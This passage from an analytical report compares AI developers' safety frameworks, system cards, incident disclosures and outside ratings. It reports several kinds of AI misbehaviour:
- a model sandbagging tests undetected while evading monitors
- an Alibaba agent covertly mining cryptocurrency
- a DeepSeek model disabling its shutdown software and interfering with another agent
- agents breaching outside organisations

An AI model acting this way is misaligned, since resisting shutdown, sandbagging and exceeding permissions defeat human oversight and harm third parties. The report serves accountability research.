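In the new text, Naver writes that it refined the Beta's misuse risks and reclassified them as risks within its services, but it does not mention what happened to the Beta's loss of control category. Its AI Safety Center oversees safety "from the model to the service", so staff may still test for these risks internally. However, the public no longer has a testing schedule to hold the company to.

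Naver's announcement adds little. Lee (2026), in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services*, reports that Naver presented the new version at a safety forum in Seoul on 8 July and described it as an expansion. Naver came closest to acknowledging the lost evaluation cycle when it said its criteria had moved from a single performance-based standard to context, use and impact. Lee mentions no dropped commitments.

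Naver still keeps the old text online, both as a document and as an August 2024 post in English, so anyone can make the comparison above. But the document's cover, which gives only the original date of June 2024, names the AI Safety Center as its manager. Naver founded that centre in March 2026, so it must have edited at least the cover since then without adding a revision date. The edit seems harmless, because the evaluation cycle and risk categories match the 2024 post, but it would still be better to preserve an exact copy of the original.

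Anthropic and Naver both abandoned a three-month evaluation cycle. Anthropic disclosed that it had missed a deadline and explained why it wanted a longer interval, while Naver published a new document that omits the cycle.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's version history

China also has a public version history, although it records different information. AI45Lab lists F1.5 of the Shanghai framework as an incremental update of F1.0 and describes a new safety report. Another entry announces software for evaluating models and diagnosing their problems.

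This helps researchers see how test results change from one generation of models to the next, but it does not show which of the framework's recommendations the laboratory has changed, or why. Because the Shanghai framework is guidance, the laboratory could weaken a recommendation without releasing any company from a promise. A record of changes to the wording would matter much more if a Chinese developer adopted the text as its own policy.

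### The argument over the 2026 retreats

Anthropic says it ended its pause pledge because of a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

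GovAI partly accepts this reasoning and would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow. A pledge that a company expects to break could mislead governments into thinking they don't need to act. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures.

That worry is serious because every company can make the collective action argument. If each developer will pause only when its competitors are safe or far behind, none has to pause first. A unilateral promise is valuable partly because it commits one company to pause without waiting for the others. Even if the company might later abandon the promise, employees can cite it when commercial pressure grows.

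*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a harsher criticism made in October by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin listed the new policy and Anthropic's huge spending on computing and on faster AI research among several decisions that he thinks are hard to reconcile with the company's stated concern for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly decisions that favored safety, including the company's support for SB 53, strict filtering of biology requests and the delayed release of its Mythos model.

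Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic lost a lot through these decisions, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. They are evidence that the company sometimes accepts losses for safety. But Anthropic made them case by case, whereas a pledge is meant to let outsiders predict what the company will decide next.

Anthropic's changelog recorded most of the changes that weakened the company's commitments, but it did not prevent any of them. A changelog lets critics quote the old text, ask for reasons and notice a pattern, which can make a company more reluctant to weaken its next promise. But a company that documents its changes carefully also gives critics more evidence than one that simply replaces a document, so judging companies only by the changes that are easy to see would reward the less open ones.

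Only a rule that a company cannot change alone could prevent it from weakening its framework, and current laws contain few such rules. SB 53 requires a framework to cover certain subjects, including the risks from internal use of models, but lets the company decide how strict to be. Calvin argues that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, Anthropic's most detailed commitments about its internal models are in its voluntary policy, which it can change without justifying the change to California.

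## What developers have published and reported in practice

Leading US developers publish detailed tests of their models' dangerous abilities, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published almost no such tests of their own flagship models by June 2026. Outside groups in China have since filled part of this gap, and DeepSeek paid for one of their assessments. The US companies have been less open about incidents than about these tests, and some incidents took months to become public.

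### The system cards compared

The Future of Life Institute compared one flagship model from each company, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table gives the conclusions that eight of these developers published about their own models. The outside testers include SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity.

| Developer and model | Biological and chemical | Cyber | Automated AI research | Deception and misalignment | Outside testers |
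|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Needs at least ASL-3 safeguards; below the threshold for novel weapons | Similar to Opus 4.6 | Below threshold | Risk "very low" | UK AI Security Institute |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | High, below Critical | Below High | No evidence of severe misalignment | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, UK and US government bodies |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below alert level | Alert level reached, below critical level | Below alert level | Below alert level | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
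| Meta, Muse Spark | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Moderate | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Apollo, Irregular, SecureBio and others |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Scores, no risk level | Scores, no risk level | Nothing | Scores, no risk level | Not specified |
| DeepSeek, V4 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | None mentioned |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | Nothing | One score | Nothing | Nothing | None |
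| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | None mentioned |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same version of their models that they had tested in the final round. Google DeepMind changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last round but described the changes. Changes after testing matter because further training can alter what a model can do and what it refuses to do. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI also reported tests on versions with the usual refusals reduced or removed, which give a better idea of what someone could do after getting around the safeguards.

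The best cards include a baseline for comparing scores. One of OpenAI's biology tests has three questions about each of 52 laboratory protocols. OpenAI also gave the test to 12 people with PhDs and published their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as that of a strong expert. Google DeepMind measured how well Gemini could change people's beliefs and compared the results with those of a method that did not use AI.

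xAI's card is much thinner. The company published scores on standard biology and cyber tests but did not assign the model a risk level, so readers cannot tell what score would have worried it. It did report that Grok 4.1 was more deceptive and manipulative than its predecessor, which is the kind of unflattering result that makes a card worth reading.

Meta's disclosure has improved the most. In an earlier edition of the comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that Meta mentioned expert-designed weapons tests for its Llama 4 model but did not explain what they covered or how they worked. For Muse Spark, Meta published more than 50 pages on dangerous capabilities and acknowledged that the model would pose a high biological and chemical risk without safeguards.

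#### What the cards leave out

None of these flagship cards reports a new controlled trial of how much the model helps people carry out a dangerous task. Anthropic had run such trials for Opus 4.6, including one in which experts with PhDs had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Panoplia Laboratories ran another with novices in a laboratory, but the Google model in that trial was Gemini 2.5 Pro. A written test can show that a model knows the right answer, but not whether a beginner could use it in a laboratory.

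No company in the comparison reported hiring outsiders to check its own dangerous-capability tests and the conclusions it drew from them. Outside testers usually run separate tests, often in very little time. The longest continuous access OpenAI gave a tester before a release was between two and three weeks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from that period, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in the system card. Anthropic lets evaluators publish after a company review, which can lead to redactions.

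### The newest US cards

Anthropic and OpenAI published cards for their next flagship models within two days of each other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, on the final versions unless it noted otherwise, and METR tested the model's ability to automate AI research.

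Anthropic concluded that the model crossed its CB-1 threshold, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, which would require it to be able to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon of either kind.

Another result in the card shows how much room a company has to interpret its own tests. Anthropic tested how well a version of the model without safeguards could run a simulated online influence campaign, and the score fell within the range for the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy to separate strong models from weaker ones, and because its targets were simulated people. These objections are fair, but a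 threshold does little to constrain a company that can question the test after a model reaches it. Anthropic did publish the result, which allows readers to dispute its interpretation.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed on 3 September. OpenAI reported that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber ability. With the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

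OpenAI also found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. This finding could cast doubt on the test results that make up most of the document, and OpenAI deserves credit for including it. The company added that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

OpenAI has corrected the card since then. By 29 September its change log had six entries, including new figures for a health test that the company had misconfigured and the removal of a confusing chart. Without the log, someone who had read the card on the first day could not easily tell that the figures had changed.

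Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside groups that tested the model before its release on 22 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of agent tests, which the company ran without its production safeguards. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that Anthropic again assessed high-stakes risks from misalignment as low for Mythos 5.2, released in November.

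### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

The only relevant figure in the Chinese developers' flagship documents came from Z.ai, which reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a test of how well models find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai used the score to show what the model could do, not to assess its risks. It also indicated that it had released the same version it put through its final safety tests, but did not say what they were. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release.

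Little had changed since the previous edition, in which the Future of Life Institute found no dangerous-capability results for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. But companies may have run tests without publishing the results. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly evaluated frontier risks in 2025 but did not publish the evaluation.

Two research papers also show that Chinese developers sometimes publish unflattering results. In the first, the peer-reviewed *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues at DeepSeek compared R1's safety with that of other companies' models and rated it moderate, roughly level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 did better when they added DeepSeek's external risk controls.

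The R1 evaluation mainly measured whether the model gave harmful or biased answers and whether users could trick it into giving them. It did not measure how much the model could help a skilled attacker. But DeepSeek had shown that it could publish a serious safety evaluation and compare itself with competitors, which makes its silence about V4 harder to explain.

The second paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how an Alibaba team trained an AI agent called ROME. Through security alerts, the team discovered that the agent had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer and had used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do either. The team treated this as an unwanted side effect of training the agent by trial and error.

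Alibaba's researchers reported this in a paper that was mainly about how to train agents. The report gave other developers a concrete example of an agent acting without permission during training, which is more useful than a general promise of openness. However, the disclosure depended on the researchers choosing to write about it, and anyone who read only the documents for Alibaba's flagship model would have missed it.

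#### Outside tests of DeepSeek's models

On 26 November 2026, Concordia AI published a safety evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 that DeepSeek had commissioned. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the group designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek agreed on the payment in advance and could not review, revise or veto the findings.

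These terms give DeepSeek less control over the published findings than OpenAI has over what outside testers contribute to its system cards. However, if the number in the model's name is its release date, as it was for a later DeepSeek model, the evaluation appeared 15 weeks after release. People who started using the model in August had to decide whether to trust it without these findings.

A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, ran 34 evaluations involving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The group, whose core members come from Tsinghua University in Beijing, received no funding from DeepSeek and used the same programming interface as any other customer.

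Fangcun found that the model was safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests. But after a warning that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere with it.

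The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so Fangcun cautioned that it might behave differently in normal use. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said that the tests highlighted problems common to large AI models and did not single out DeepSeek. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports his argument that outsiders have more opportunity to scrutinise open-weight models than closed ones. That is true of a model's internal workings, which researchers can study only if they have the weights. Fangcun's tests did not require the weights, so a similar group could run them on a closed model if its developer allowed it.

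### Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk reports

Shanghai AI Laboratory has twice used its framework to test other developers' models, which makes its reports an unusual source of information about Chinese models. The first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), covered seven areas of risk. In each area, the researchers set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for intolerable risk.

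None of the models crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. A few reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication.

The second report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, followed in February 2026. It covers five areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It does not cover biological or chemical risks. The researchers chose 13 models, including some from Alibaba, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. None of the 13 is from DeepSeek.

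For the cyber tests, the researchers gave each model the same set of hacking tools and placed it in four increasingly difficult situations:

- a single computer with a known vulnerability
- several computers, only some of them vulnerable
- a chain of attacks in which each step opens the way to the next
- a target with active defences, such as a commercial firewall

| Model | Single target | Several computers | Chained attack | Active defences | Overall |
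|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Grok-4 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

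The best Chinese model scored well below Claude and GPT-5.2 but above Gemini and Grok. Most models struggled once they had to identify vulnerable computers. The researchers concluded that the models had limited ability to attack on their own but could be powerful tools for human attackers.

The results for defended targets warrant more caution. The researchers write in their summary that every model failed to get past the defences, but their scores credit three models with some success. They also write that only reasoning models succeeded, although they classify one of the three, MiniMax-M2.1, as a standard model. The scores for chained attacks are easier to reconcile with the summary because a model could earn partial credit without completing the chain.

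In the persuasion tests, models shifted people's opinions in the intended direction in 82.2% to 98.8% of cases. Any positive shift counted as a success, however small, so these figures don't show how much opinions changed. The researchers also had models try to influence other AI agents in simulated votes and reported success rates of 65% to 94%.

The report gives the public comparable third-party cyber scores for Qwen3-max and GLM-4.7, whose developers had published no cyber risk assessment for them. But the laboratory tested models that others had already developed, so its reports cannot show what Alibaba or Z.ai knew before release or whether a bad result would have delayed the release.

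### The reports that developers promised

Anthropic has delivered the risk reports it promised. The company published a redacted edition in August 2026. In its September system card, which drew on that edition, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It promised a report every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027.

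G42 also published its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) in October 2025, eight months after its framework. It was the first of the promised annual reports, so the second was due around October 2026.

The report is mostly about how G42 organises its work. It describes an executive council, two review committees, a network of staff ambassadors and an anonymous hotline that an outside company runs. G42 counts 23 initiatives to put its principles into practice, some of which it had not yet started. It reports that 92% of its full-time employees had completed basic training in AI and its risks.

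Some of this is useful, such as the details that one of the committees can halt a project in extreme cases and that G42 keeps a record of every model it is developing from the design stage onwards. Readers can also learn who would review a dangerous model. But the report contains no results from tests for biological, chemical or cyber risks, and readers cannot tell from it whether G42 has such a model. The report also does not give the number of incidents or identify any project that a committee stopped.

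To put its framework into practice, G42 had announced an open evaluation platform called the X-Risks Leaderboard, which would measure the risks of AI models in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The October report included no such results. It highlighted two other leaderboards, one for medical models and one for Arabic text, but did not mention X-Risks, and it described G42's work on testing models in high-risk situations as "still developing". An annual transparency report would have been an obvious place to publish the leaderboard's results, though the omission does not prove that G42 abandoned it.

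Naver's record is harder to judge because its promise was general. It is unclear whether any edition of its AI Safety Progress Report includes results from tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the regular model evaluations that Naver planned in 2024.

### How long incidents took to become public

In 2026, three US companies had incidents that outsiders learned about only weeks or months later. Such incidents show how quickly a company shares information it did not plan to produce, whereas system cards describe tests it planned.

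| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | 10 to 15 weeks |
| Anthropic's breaches of three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google's incident | May | Google confirmed it in September, after a press report | About four months |

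Part of the delay can be the time a company takes to notice a problem. OpenAI learned of the Medicare incident in August, so it took between ten days and almost six weeks to tell the Australian government. None of the AI laws discussed earlier sets a deadline for telling Australian officials.

Anthropic itself disclosed its breaches, and did so before Google confirmed its incident. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the models included Opus 4.7. Anthropic's system card for that model, published by early June, had described its overall alignment risk as "very low". Anthropic later raised this to "low", a reasonable correction that shows even a long and careful card can miss something important.

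Outsiders learned of another incident much sooner because the victim announced it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

These dates do not show that US companies have more incidents than Chinese, Korean or Emirati ones. If a company has disclosed nothing, its agents may have stayed within their limits, or it may run fewer tests in which they could break out. It may also have missed an incident or reported one privately to a regulator. Alibaba's account of the cryptocurrency mining shows that such behaviour is not limited to American models. Until the press report in September, outsiders could not tell that Google had had an incident in May.

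## What company surveys and outside ratings show

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind get the best marks for disclosure in outside ratings, but xAI does no better than Alibaba or Z.ai. No single rating covers developers from all four countries. The best-known index includes three Chinese developers but omits South Korea's Naver and the UAE's G42. Both appear in the most detailed study of frameworks, which includes no Chinese developer.

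### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies: five from the United States, three from China and Mistral from France. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, including information sharing and safety frameworks. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades from A to F. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the experts agreed.

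| Company | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Overall score (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | D- | F | 0.33 |

The information-sharing grade covers much more than test results and reports to governments. Only one of its ten indicators deals directly with serious incidents and government notification. Others cover the standing instructions a company gives its model, its lobbying on safety laws and its leaders' public statements about extreme risks. One records whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another whether it endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could therefore improve its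 grade without publishing any new test results.

Only Anthropic, of the nine companies, publishes both its models' standing instructions and a model specification. OpenAI publishes only a specification, and xAI publishes only some of its models' instructions. Neither kind of document reports test results.

The institute tried to be fair to the Chinese companies by giving the experts a summary of Chinese law for each area. On incident reporting, however, its evidence for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba consists of the same two sets of rules on unlawful content, so the experts could not distinguish a company that reports promptly and in detail from one that does the minimum. The institute writes that the ratings of all three largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than independent leadership on safety.

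DeepSeek's F for safety frameworks is also out of date, because the company published its policy summary six months after the evidence deadline. Z.ai and Alibaba did slightly better than DeepSeek, partly because the experts gave them credit for their dedicated safety teams. xAI finished only one step above them, although it had published a framework.

The experts sharply criticized changes to frameworks, concluding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another thought that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, so a reader who saw only the letter grades would miss this criticism.

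### The survey question about notifying authorities

The institute also sent the companies a 35-question survey in April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered in 2025.

One survey question was whether the company had a formal, written policy of notifying outside authorities if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold. The survey defined this threshold as a level of risk that bars deployment under the company's own framework. The policy had to apply even if the company never released the model. Companies could answer that they had no such policy, that they would notify a regulator, that they would notify a regulator and eventually the public, or that they had some other arrangement.

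This is a good question because it covers warnings given before anything has gone wrong, so a company that only reports incidents would have to answer no.

OpenAI answered that it had no such policy. The institute recommends that OpenAI commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Google DeepMind chose "other" and quoted its clause about sharing information on unmitigated risks. It also said it had recently published version 3.1 of its framework, so that version seems to keep the clause.

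One company answered "regulator-only notification" in the 2026 survey, and it was very probably Z.ai. Z.ai gave the same answer in the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 survey, while OpenAI and xAI answered that they had no policy. Of the other companies that replied in 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave different answers, and Anthropic had removed its notification promise two months before the survey went out.

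If Z.ai's answer is accurate, the company has a firmer policy of warning its regulator than OpenAI does. This would be an important exception to the usual picture of US companies as more open. But it is unclear what the policy covers, because the question assumes a company has a framework with a threshold, and Z.ai has not published one. Z.ai's answer may refer to an internal document or to its duties under Chinese law, which mainly concern unlawful content.

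#### How far to trust the answers

Z.ai's other answers conflict, which is a reason for caution. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that it had published its safety framework and was still putting it into practice. In 2026 it said it had not published one. METR's December 2025 count did not include a Z.ai framework either, so the earlier answer was probably wrong or based on a looser idea of what counts as a framework.

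In the 2025 survey, Z.ai also reported that it had trained its latest model to be good at potentially dangerous tasks and then tested it, listing biology, chemistry, cyberattacks, persuasion and politics. This kind of test is demanding, and OpenAI and xAI both answered that they had not done it. But Z.ai gave no results, so outsiders cannot tell how dangerous the model was or how thorough the tests were. Z.ai also claimed to have 24-hour contacts with relevant government agencies for particular kinds of risk, which only those agencies could confirm.

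American companies' answers have problems too. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether the flagship model they released was the same version they had tested. Google DeepMind chose the option for a company that had changed the model but explicitly described all the changes. In a comment, however, it said that the changes were very minor and that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention them. The comment is more informative than the selected option, so a table that lists only the selected options can mislead.

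Answers that make a company look bad are easier to believe. OpenAI disclosed that it had used its flagship model broadly inside the company for a period before outside testers finished their work. It had little reason to invent this, and the information is useful because a dangerous model can cause harm before its public release.

### The study of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, written by researchers all then at SaferAI, was narrower, scoring only what each company had promised in its framework and ignoring system cards, surveys and research papers. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with lower scores for wording such as "may consider". One researcher scored the sections on identifying, analysing and reducing risks,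 a second scored governance, and two others reviewed the results. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores.

Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42 was third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and every other US company in the study. Naver was second from last with 10%. The median was 18%. The table shows five companies' overall scores and their scores on three openness criteria.

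| Company | Overall | Reporting on risks to the public | Describing how it makes decisions | Sharing information with industry and governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 50% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 10% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

OpenAI's and G42's scores are almost opposites. OpenAI made detailed promises to the public about its major deployments, but wrote only that it would work with governments and industry, without specifying what it would share with them. G42 promised less to the public, but in its full framework it committed to sharing threat intelligence with industry partners and "more detailed information with the UAE Government".

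G42 names the recipient, so it is more specific than Google DeepMind, which refers only to "appropriate government authorities". The words the researchers quote give no deadline and no event that would trigger the promise, so it is unclear when officials in Abu Dhabi would learn of a dangerous model.

G42's rating involves an obvious conflict of interest. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, and they based their criteria on an approach to risk management that several of them had developed. A framework written with SaferAI's help would naturally fit those criteria well. Readers can check G42's promise to the UAE government for themselves, but the company's third place overall is weaker evidence.

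Naver received 75% for describing its governance, the same as OpenAI and G42. It received 90% for giving its board the final decision and 90% for specifying how often it would test its models, close to Anthropic's 100%. It was outside the leading group on reporting to the public and sharing information with industry and governments. Naver's overall score was low mainly because it said little about identifying, analysing and reducing severe risks, where it scored 7% to 8%.

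#### Scores that no longer apply

Some of these scores are based on commitments that the companies have since dropped. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which received 90% for sharing information partly because it promised to notify the US government. Anthropic later removed that promise. The researchers also scored Naver's old framework, which included a testing schedule that the July 2026 rewrite removed. Both companies would probably score lower on these criteria today.

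xAI's score of 75% for reporting on risks to the public also looks too generous. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same score, but xAI's August 2025 framework said only that it "may publish" information. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that xAI clearly stated which risks it covered, which is useful but much less than a promise to publish results. The paper also notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

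No company scored above zero on whether it promises to let outside evaluators write and publish their reports without interference. Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI partly provides for this, but only for a pilot programme.

#### Changes to xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

xAI and Google DeepMind both updated their frameworks while the researchers were working, which allowed them to compare the old and new texts. They found several weaker promises and no clear explanation for them.

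| Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing | Committed to having outsiders test its safeguards | No such commitment |
| xAI: law enforcement | Would notify "immediately" | "May notify" |
| Google DeepMind: updating its safety arguments | "Will be updated" | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: automated AI research | Threshold gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example | Threshold refers to "historical rates" |
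| Google DeepMind: oversight | Named three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

xAI's later version dates from August 2025, and Google DeepMind's is version 3.0 from that September. In version 3.0 Google DeepMind also allowed itself to justify a release by arguing that it would add little to the risk from competitors' models.

xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks when it came out in July 2025. A month later, xAI published a final framework without them. The researchers do not claim that Grok 4's results caused the change, and a company may have good reasons to replace a poor threshold. But without a changelog, outsiders cannot tell why xAI removed the thresholds.

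The researchers contrast these updates with Anthropic's version 3.0, for which the company published extensive reasons. The index's experts criticised the content of that same update. Both judgements are reasonable, because a company can explain a change well even when the change weakens its framework.

### Hiroshima reports and Stanford's index

The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, launched a voluntary reporting scheme in February 2025. Developers of advanced AI complete a long questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes every submission in full. Because everyone answers the same questions, readers can compare companies more easily using these submissions than using the companies' frameworks, although the companies write the answers themselves.

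Among the nine companies in its index, the Future of Life Institute found substantive submissions from only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had submitted nothing. The institute notes that none of these three is based in a G7 country, which may explain their absence, but it cites no rule excluding them and describes the scheme as one for organisations that develop advanced AI. Meta, xAI and Mistral, all based in G7 countries, had not submitted anything either, so a missing report is weak evidence of a difference between Chinese and Western companies.

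Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, first published in October 2023, rates how open developers are about their models in general. It covers subjects that safety frameworks barely address, such as the sources of training data, on which DeepSeek scored zero. A developer could describe its data in detail and still publish nothing about biological risks, so a high score would not show that it is open about severe risks.

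### Where the ratings agree and what they miss

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear in both the index and the study of frameworks. Both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. This agreement means less than it would if the rankings were independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to assess safety frameworks, though its own experts did the grading.

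The index puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta, while *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. According to the paper, Meta's framework was more explicit about how a model could cause harm and how the company would monitor it after release, whereas Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary wording. The index also considers research and model cards, where Google DeepMind is stronger, though a company can publish these without committing to keep doing so.

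Neither rating can reflect information that companies share in confidence. For example, the Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information under their agreement, but according to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incidents were involved. The raters also cannot see the confidential summaries that large developers send to California.

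This problem is worst for companies without a framework. The study of twelve frameworks left them out, and they received low grades in the index. If DeepSeek had given its unpublished 2025 risk evaluation to officials in Beijing, the experts would have had no way to know, and DeepSeek would probably still have received an F.

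## Why disclosure differs between countries and companies

Laws best explain the minimum that developers publish. They are much less help in explaining why Anthropic publishes far more than the minimum, or why DeepSeek has published a risk policy and Alibaba has not. Industry figures, journalists and researchers have suggested several other causes, most of which fit some companies well and others badly.

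Two counts show how often leading Chinese developers publish safety results. SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results by launch, according to The Indian Express. The count includes years when few developers anywhere published such results, and SemiAnalysis gave no figure for US companies. Concordia AI counted companies instead and found that five of China's ten leading developers reported safety results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*.

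| Explanation | Support | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies answer to regulators | Partial | Regulators see a lot, but little of it concerns severe risks |
| Companies publish what the law requires | Strong for the minimum, weak beyond it | Updates cluster around legal deadlines, but the first frameworks came before the laws |
| Companies behind the frontier have less to disclose | Weak | Developers can report that a model is below a threshold |
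| Political control keeps Chinese companies quiet | Mostly assertion | Chinese companies have published some unflattering results |
| Companies disclose to those they need to reassure | Plausible, but mostly inference | The incentives are clear, but few companies confirm them |
| Open weights let outsiders do the testing | Weak | Outside tests come after release and miss much of what the developer knows |

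### Chinese companies answer to regulators

The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* reports that Chinese industry insiders responded to the criticism in February 2026 by arguing that their companies reduce risks in their own way and that nobody should judge them from a Western perspective. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* supports their argument, reporting that the Chinese government imposes many safeguards itself and does not rely on voluntary promises. A company that has already satisfied officials might see little point in making the same promise to the public.

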